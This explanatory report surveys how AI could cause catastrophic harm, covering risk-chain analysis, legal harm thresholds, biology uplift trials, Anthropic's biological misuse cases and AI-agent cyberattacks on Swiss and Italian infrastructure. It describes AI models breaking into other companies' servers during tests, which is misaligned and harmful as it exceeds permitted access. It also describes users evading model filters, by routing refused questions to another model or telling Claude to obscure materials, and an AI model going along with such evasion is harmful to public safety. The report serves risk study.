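# How AI could cause large-scale harm beyond what current use shows: ten pathways and how analysts classify them

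## What makes an AI impact high-stakes, and what is already visible

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with human thought, such as writing, programming, recognising images or planning. The best-known systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text or computer code. Many now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction.

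Most harm from AI so far has fallen on one person or one company at a time. Researchers and governments also study high-stakes impacts, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, very large economic loss or lasting damage to a society's institutions. Several routes to such harm begin with intermediate capability, which exceeds that of the systems in general use but falls short of matching people in every field. These routes do not require superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at everything, though popular arguments about high-stakes harm often focus on it. Whether a system with intermediate capability does great damage depends heavily on who has it, how many copies run and what it is connected to.

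### Hazard, event, consequence

A pathway is a chain of steps from an AI capability or use to a harm, and each step has to happen for the harm to follow. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides such chains into three parts, using definitions from international risk standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a stove. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, such as the oil catching fire. A consequence is the outcome of the event, such as a burnt-out kitchen. Smaller conditions connect these parts, such as the cook having left the room or the smoke alarm lacking a battery, and changing one of them can break the chain.

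In Chin's cyber example, the hazard is a model that can attack computer systems, the event is an attack, and the consequence is the failure of critical infrastructure. Chin places the capability at the start of the chain, as a hazard, because it is dual-use. Intruders can use it to find security holes, but so can engineers who want to fix them.

Every step in the chain has to happen, so the probability of the harm is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each taken given that the earlier ones have happened. If a chain has four steps and each has a one-in-ten chance, the harm has a one-in-10,000 chance. If AI raises one step to nine in ten, the harm becomes nine times as likely, but its chance is still below one in a thousand. In disputes about AI risks, one side often focuses on the ninefold increase and the other on the steps that remain hard. The calculation also covers only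 one attempt by one route, while other routes may lead to the same harm and an attacker who fails can try again.

The scheme fits some harms better than others. Chin treats the climate effects of data centres as a continuous process with no single event. Chin writes under "event" that anything might trigger a war that grows out of an international race to build AI. Each of Chin's chains depicts one scenario among many, and Chin doesn't assign them probabilities.

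### How much harm is catastrophic

Analysts use "catastrophic" for amounts of harm that can differ by a factor of many thousands. Chin uses it for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge the severity of 24 AI risks, so they needed a finer scale. It has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

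Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, concerns "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York first set the threshold at 100 people in its RAISE Act, then lowered it to California's 50, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls virtually identical. For *Forecasting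 Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a death threshold close to California's but a much higher damage threshold, asking about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Source | People harmed | Money lost | Other harm that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | Several million deaths | No figure | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |
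| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale harm, such as global democratic collapse |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | None |

No single conversion turns one of these scales into another. An incident that killed 51 people would be catastrophic under California's SB 53, but Saeri and colleagues would class it as "substantial", two levels below their highest. Dividing each money threshold by the matching number of people gives $100,000 per death for Saeri and colleagues, $20 million per person killed or seriously injured for SB 53, and $2 billion per death for the Forecasting Research Institute. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, a loss about as large as the damage from Hurricane Katrina therefore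 ranks equally with a million deaths. They concede that their levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The forecasts depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would meet its threshold by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 70%. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The dates also differ, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think the two groups disagreed about AI far more than they do.

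A low threshold suits a law like SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The definition is otherwise narrow. It applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It excludes lawful federal government activity. A market crash of any size that began with many trading programs selling at once would therefore fall outside the definition, as would a slow decline of trust in elections.

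### Intermediate capability, and the date of its effects

Research on the effects of AI long split into two camps, one concerned with systems already in use and the other with future machines as intelligent as people. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) tried to define a category between them. Baum defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or is under active development with a clear path to being built and deployed. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls between the two.

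Near-term AI is defined by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, so, as Baum points out, the labels do not always match when the AI is in use. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. A targeting program installed in it today would be near-term AI, even though it would have a working life of decades. Human-level AI might arrive within a few years and would still be "long-term". Baum also expected the labels to shift over time, and they have. A program that can do a day's software engineering on its own was at best medium-term AI in 2020, but anyone can now buy access to one.

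Baum discusses a rival definition by the legal scholar Edward Parson and colleagues, which is based on control instead of ability. They define medium-term AI as AI that people use on a greater scale and in more complex ways than today's, but that remains substantially under human direction. This definition is convenient for questions of governance but awkward for incidents in which a system of ordinary ability acts outside its instructions, because the system no longer fits the definition even though it hasn't become more capable.

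Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, go further and object to the single timeline. They argue that when a capability appears and when its effects are felt are separate questions, and that each is a matter of degree. Algorithms already in use may entrench inequalities that outlast the algorithms by generations. Applications that need large amounts of data may change what people regard as private, in ways that may be hard to undo. Researchers who equate "long-term" with "advanced AI" tend to overlook such cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe most of their own work as addressing them, since it concerns the medium- to long-term effects of near- to medium-term capabilities.

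They also separate two reasons for choosing a subject: how certain an effect is and how extreme it might be. The distinction helps address a familiar objection from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. The comparison is weaker for intermediate capability, since researchers can test existing systems and measure what they do. It still has some force for the later steps of a pathway, where a laboratory result has to lead to an event in the world and there are few measurements.

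### AI as a risk factor

In some pathways, AI contributes to a catastrophe without directly causing it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive one, but it might push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea to AI that was already in use at the time.

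One of their chains runs from social media to pandemics. Platforms earn money from advertising, so their AI recommendation systems select material that keeps people on the site. Emotionally charged material does this well, especially when it provokes anger. Users see more of what they already believe, opinion polarises, and false claims spread more easily among people who distrust the other side. Then a dangerous virus appears for reasons unrelated to AI. Quarantine, masks and mass vaccination work only if most people cooperate, but many now refuse, so more people die than would have otherwise.

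In the product above, AI raises the probability that an outbreak becomes a disaster without changing the probability of an outbreak. The same damage to public trust would weaken the response to climate change, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a similar chain from an AI arms race to nuclear war. Such a risk factor can matter a great deal because it affects several dangers at once.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen establish a plausible mechanism that needs no future invention, but their argument is stronger on the existence of the links than on their size. False claims about vaccines circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much of that was due to recommendation systems or how many deaths followed, and they call deductions about relative magnitude from their diagram "speculative at best". They also leave out most of the benefits of AI, which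 might include faster vaccine design, so they do not claim that its net effect on pandemic risk is bad.

### The picture in December 2026

OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). AI agents have also progressed from short tasks to long ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours by this measure. The tasks mostly involved software.

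Harm is visible too. Saeri and colleagues count fraud with deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) among the harms people already suffer daily. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its model in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked other attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

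Lawsuits already allege that AI has harmed ordinary users. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users.

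None of these incidents comes near a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A billion people have used AI for some time without such a disaster, which is real evidence about the risk from publicly available models, but the laboratories hold stronger ones. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its systems had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It said one of the models involved was "even more capable" than the newest one on sale. Anthropic soon disclosed intrusions by three of its own models, one of which was an internal research model.

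SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models in-house and to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials learn more than the public does. Public use is still the better guide to effects that appear only when millions of people take part, but it provides late and incomplete evidence of what a small group could do with the most capable system.

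### How an impact can outgrow present experience

Fraud is the clearest case of growth in scale without any new kind of harm. A program can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a human swindler can. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) makes the same observation about science, where easily copied software could run experiments in parallel and at all hours. Defenders can copy their software too, so it is an open question whether protection can grow as easily as attack, and the answer differs from one field to the next.

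AI can also supply a missing step. Biologists struggled for years to predict how proteins fold because there were too many possibilities for people to search, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 made breakthrough progress. Harmful projects have bottlenecks too. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, and Chin notes that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store purified spores. Few people have both the equipment and the knowledge. If AI gave that knowledge to people who lack it, past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones. AI advice would change much less if the bottleneck is equipment or practical skill.

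Slow accumulation is harder to notice because no single stage need alarm anyone. On 6 May 2010, leading US share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order had set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Chin treats the episode as a precedent for gradual loss of control because, although the fall took minutes, trading had been shifting to machines for years. It shows that a system can work well every day while the conditions for its failure build up. Chin accepts that the analogy is limited, since the crash killed no one and people kept their authority over the market.

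An AI that works exactly as its makers intended can still be dangerous because of how it interacts with other systems. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how AI could undermine that confidence by making hidden launch sites easier to find. In a crisis, a government that feared losing its missiles this way might fire them first. Tests of the AI alone would not reveal this danger, because it depends on how rival governments respond.

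The ten cases below draw on these mechanisms, often more than one at a time. The evidence for them ranges from laboratory trials and real incidents to simulations and published arguments, so its strength varies widely. The same questions apply to each case: what have people already observed, which steps are still missing, what evidence bears on those steps, and who disagrees?

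## Biological weapons: trials of AI help for laboratory novices

A person who wanted to start an epidemic would need to obtain materials, produce a dangerous microbe in a laboratory and release it in a way that made it spread. Very few people with the necessary laboratory skills want to kill, but AI could help people who do want to kill learn those skills. This would be misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses AI to cause. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI help than with other available help, such as the internet. The internet is the right comparison because anyone could find textbooks and instructional videos there long before chatbots existed.

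Researchers have no known attack of this kind to study, so they test some of the steps. Written tests gave an early warning when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. To find out, a METR researcher joined Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, in the summer of 2025.

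### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

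The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no teaching. Each task description stated only the goal, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging for both groups, and AI tools for the internet group. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

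Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The middle three formed the core because together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the completion rate for each task.

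| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times the internet group's rate.

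The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That difference is significant on its own, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

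### What nine successes can show

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups when so few participants finished the core. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Outside experts and superforecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%. Only nine participants finished in all, and one more in the AI group would have made the two counts equal. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

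The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the two results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave average novices a very large advantage, such as a fivefold one, but a doubling remains quite possible.

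The success rates themselves are a poor guide to what a lone attacker could do. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also presented the tasks separately and simplified some of them, so no participant carried out a project from start to finish. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions, while an attacker could take years.

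The trial also shows how multiplying the average success rates of a pathway's steps can underestimate the chance of completing all of them. Multiplying the internet group's rates for the three core tasks gives about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three, more than five times as many. The rates were not independent, because participants had to succeed with cells before they could try to produce the virus, and people who did well at one task tended to do well at another. An accurate estimate would multiply each step's chance of success given success at the earlier steps.

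### The same question on a computer

A second study published in the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

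The researchers also had scores on four sets of problems from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that they knew less. The novices' absolute accuracy also stayed low, rising from about 5% to about 17% according to the critique *Novice Uplift?*. Still, the lower end of the interval is well above one, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

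The two studies measured different things, which explains much of the gap. A written problem comes with the question already written, usually by an expert, and ends when the person submits an answer. In the laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the model's advice and carry it out by hand. A novice may spend a week on a bad suggestion that an expert could discard. Finishing the laboratory work also depends on many successive steps, so a model that helps with most of them can leave the completion rate almost unchanged.

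Both studies found that people used the models poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A study described in Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) similarly suggests that access to AI may not help the public make better health decisions.

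Poor use of AI models is weak protection, because people learn and products become easier to use. The models' safeguards also did not do much in the computer study, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Many readers concluded from the laboratory result that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this interpretation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose components and a method for joining them. AI should have been especially useful for these choices, because participants could make them at a screen.

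Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 people who requested materials had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used wrong components and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of those 56 had ordered wrong components along with the right ones. On that count only 21% succeeded, which made the bench work look like the main hurdle.

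The models often caused the trouble. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that they frequently gave incorrect advice, and did so more when participants phrased their questions badly. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A 2026 model recommends the right components and method, which a mid-2025 model got wrong, and it handles badly phrased questions much better.

If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 participants would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Only 18% of the AI group completed the virus task, so even perfect results with DNA could not have raised the completion rate for the core above 18%, which is more than three times the 5.2% that the trial recorded. The reanalysis therefore weakens the trial as evidence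 about current models, but it cannot replace a new trial with those models.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words, such as recognising that cells look unhealthy. Those who regard it as a strong barrier argue that no written answer can supply it. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this view, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text. Working scientists seem to face the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

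In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a long procedure reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years by their estimate, and they accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier. But they claim that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition every year.

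*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently advanced model could become a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge" because, unlike a website, it can answer questions while the user works.

The trial gives some support to Jia and her co-authors. Its planners had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. About 80% of all participants reached the standard for measuring liquids, and people who dropped out may account for most of the rest. The degree figures show that many people can acquire the skills, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most students learn from teachers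 in a working laboratory.

The disagreement is about whether a dangerous result requires judgement that takes years to acquire. Jia and colleagues say it does not, at least on the simplest route. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because a full public demonstration would also serve as instructions. The trial's results cannot settle the question either, because participants made a virus that cannot reproduce by itself and that biologists generally consider easier to produce than influenza.

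### Five cases from Anthropic

Trials measure what people can do when researchers ask them to, but AI companies can also see what some people try to do on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used or tried to use its Claude models for research that could support a biological weapon. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

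In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter a virus at a military research institute in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer had added a feature that sent refused questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

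Claude's contribution varied widely. A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. In the third case, a customer of another reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

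The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. The researchers on both projects presented their work mainly as a search for medicines, and one told Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were specialists working on new compounds.

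These cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It considers the cases evidence that researchers linked to certain states do significant work with both peaceful and harmful uses and routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". When it examined 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

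In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) interviewed Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, who said it was impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. Military institutes also study diseases to protect their own troops. Covert access may point to secrecy, but it may also come from scientists who want the best tools and live in a country where those tools are unavailable.

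The cases also lack a comparison group of scientists working without Anthropic's models, so the company could only estimate from the conversations how much the models had helped. Outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the evidence because it withheld the identifying details.

### Many novices or a few experts

The trial tested beginners, while all five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. The expected number of widespread attacks is the number of people who try, times the chance that each succeeds, times the share of successful attacks that spread widely. All the numbers in this table are invented and cover an imaginary decade.

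| Invented example | People who try | Chance each succeeds | Share that spread widely | Expected widespread attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.001 |
| Novices, with AI raising success fivefold | 1,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 0.005 |
| Experts without AI | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Experts, with AI raising success and spread by half | 10 | 15% | 15% | 0.225 |

An expected value of 0.1 means an average of one such attack every ten decades. The fivefold uplift to novices adds 0.004 expected attacks per decade, while the much smaller uplift to experts adds 0.125, about thirty times as much. The increase is larger for experts because they start with a higher chance of success and because AI also helps them make the attack spread.

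The result changes if any successful attack counts, including one that stays local, because the last factor then drops out. Successes by novices rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and those by experts from 1 to 1.5, so the two gains are nearly equal. This matters for laws with low thresholds, which a local attack could easily exceed.

The number of people who try can reverse the ranking. If AI made the project look feasible and 100,000 novices attempted it instead of 1,000, their expected number of widespread attacks with fivefold uplift would be 0.5, more than double that of the experts. If no experts have murderous intentions, the expert rows fall to zero and all the expected attacks come from novices. Neither the trial nor the computer study measured how many people would try.

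*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts thought the chief threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states.

A forecast gives a rough idea of how much of the risk of a human-caused outbreak might come from novices. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that the likelihood of such an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. If the doubling came entirely from a fivefold rise in the risk from novices, they would have to account for a quarter of the total risk at the start. The true share could be smaller, because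 AI that helped novices that much would probably help experts too.

A chatbot trial may also miss some kinds of help that AI could give experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that tests of either alone do not reveal. Commenters on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, suggested recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers next time. Active Site also thinks it could extend its method to people with doctoral training.

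Different safeguards affect different rows of the table. A filter against known weapons lowers the novices' chance of success, but the toxin cases show that it may do little to stop specialists with a plausible medical purpose. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes work only if the company knows who its users are, and the reseller platform in the first case existed to hide their identities. The platform also had another company's model as a backup.

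## Cyberattacks: AI agents inside infrastructure operators

Breaking into a computer network takes only software, so an AI agent can in principle carry out every step. In November 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of Switzerland and Italy warned that attackers were using agents in this way. Some of the Swiss targets operate critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. An attacker who stopped many such services for weeks could cause deaths and very large economic losses, but no known attack by agents has come close to that.

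### The Swiss and Italian reports

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases of cyberattacks involving AI agents on 24 November. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the attacks hit organisations in at least two sectors, and every attack the agency knew of had succeeded. The attackers used software in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses, chooses a tool, checks the result and plans its next step. Security specialists use the same kind of software for penetration testing, in which they break into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points.

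Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports five confirmed attacks, four of which succeeded. Three of the attacks targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. Schütz said there had been no major outages. The agency does not name the victims, and nobody has publicly established who the attackers were.

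Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported that by 2 December the agency had confirmed attacks on ten institutions in four sectors, but only three had succeeded. At one university the attackers took data on about 8,000 users. On 7 December Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) reported that the recent targets included six cantonal administrations.

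Oddly, the number of successes fell from four to three while the number of targets doubled. The agency may have reclassified a case, or the two counts may cover different groups of victims. Either way, neither four in five nor three in ten is a reliable success rate. Organisations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so the earliest reports probably overstated how often agents succeed.

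Less is public about Italy. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* reports that the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) had detected "several" attacks on Italian targets, but does not say how many or give any losses. Trevi (2026), in *Agenzia cyber*, lists the features the agency found distinctive, including that the attacks were fast and continued without a break. The agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, urged chief executives to deal with their "technological debt", the updates and maintenance they had put off, and warned that it could prove fatal.

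The Swiss notice does not explain how the agency knew that agents were involved, and neither do Trevi or Punto Informatico in their accounts of the Italian warning. The NCSC gives infrastructure operators technical indicators for detecting these tools, so the tools presumably leave recognisable traces. Such traces could show that an attacker ran an agent without showing how many of the decisions the agent made. An attack's speed alone would be weak evidence of an agent, because attackers have used simpler automatic programs for decades.

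Two national agencies concluded in the same week that attackers had used AI agents, so they probably had. It is less clear that the agents changed the outcome. The Swiss agency says such tools exploit easily guessed passwords and known software flaws. A competent human intruder could have exploited those too. As with Anthropic's biology cases, there is no comparison group to show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

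### Why an agent still needs a flaw

Constantin also quotes Schütz's reassurance that AI agents "cannot get into a system" unless it has a flaw. An agent can do nothing to a computer that a human intruder couldn't, so the familiar defences still work. The Swiss agency recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release.

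This is true, but few large organisations are free of flaws, and the flaw need not be serious. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reports the Italian agency's finding that agents can combine several minor weaknesses into one attack. Defenders tend to leave such weaknesses for later because each looks harmless alone. The flaw may also be previously unknown. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji says that models have become dramatically better at analysing large volumes of code. A weakness in widely used encryption would affect a great many systems at once.

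### From a break-in to mass harm

A break-in at a water company's office network does not by itself interrupt the water supply. To cause large-scale harm, attackers would also have to reach the systems that control pumps and valves, do lasting damage, do this at many operators at about the same time, and prevent quick repair. The table shows which of these steps attackers have already achieved in publicly reported cases.

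| Step | With AI | Without known use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Yes, at Swiss infrastructure operators | Yes, routinely |
| Reaching the systems that run physical equipment | Yes, with people in charge and AI-written code | Yes |
| Causing lasting physical damage | No | Yes, at single sites |
| Hitting many operators at once | Yes for break-ins, and on a small scale for water systems | Yes |
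| Outlasting repair across a region | No | No |

The evidence for physical effects comes from attacks in the summer of 2026. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on US water systems in which hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a device that played a key role in these attacks. Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the time the water attacks began. The plant then shut down for four days, but the wider electricity supply was not affected. The type of plant, the devices the hackers reached, and whether AI played any part remain unknown.

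In the water attacks, people chose the targets and AI helped them write code. That is different from an agent getting from the internet to a pump on its own. Nobody has reported that the agents in Switzerland reached such equipment. Either a failure to reach it or a decision to leave it alone would be consistent with the absence of major outages.

Lasting damage is harder to cause than a change in pressure, because engineers build in safety devices, some of them purely mechanical, that shut a machine down before it breaks. The best-known cyberattack to cause such damage destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and came to light in 2010. It hit only one plant, which was heavily guarded, and is widely thought to have required the resources of at least one state.

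Attackers have reached many organisations at once without AI. In June 2017, a destructive program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. That is about a tenth of the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Most of the damage came from wiped computers and lost business. Sky TG24 mentions recent tampering with refrigerated supply chains in France, Italy and other European countries, but does not attribute it to AI agents.

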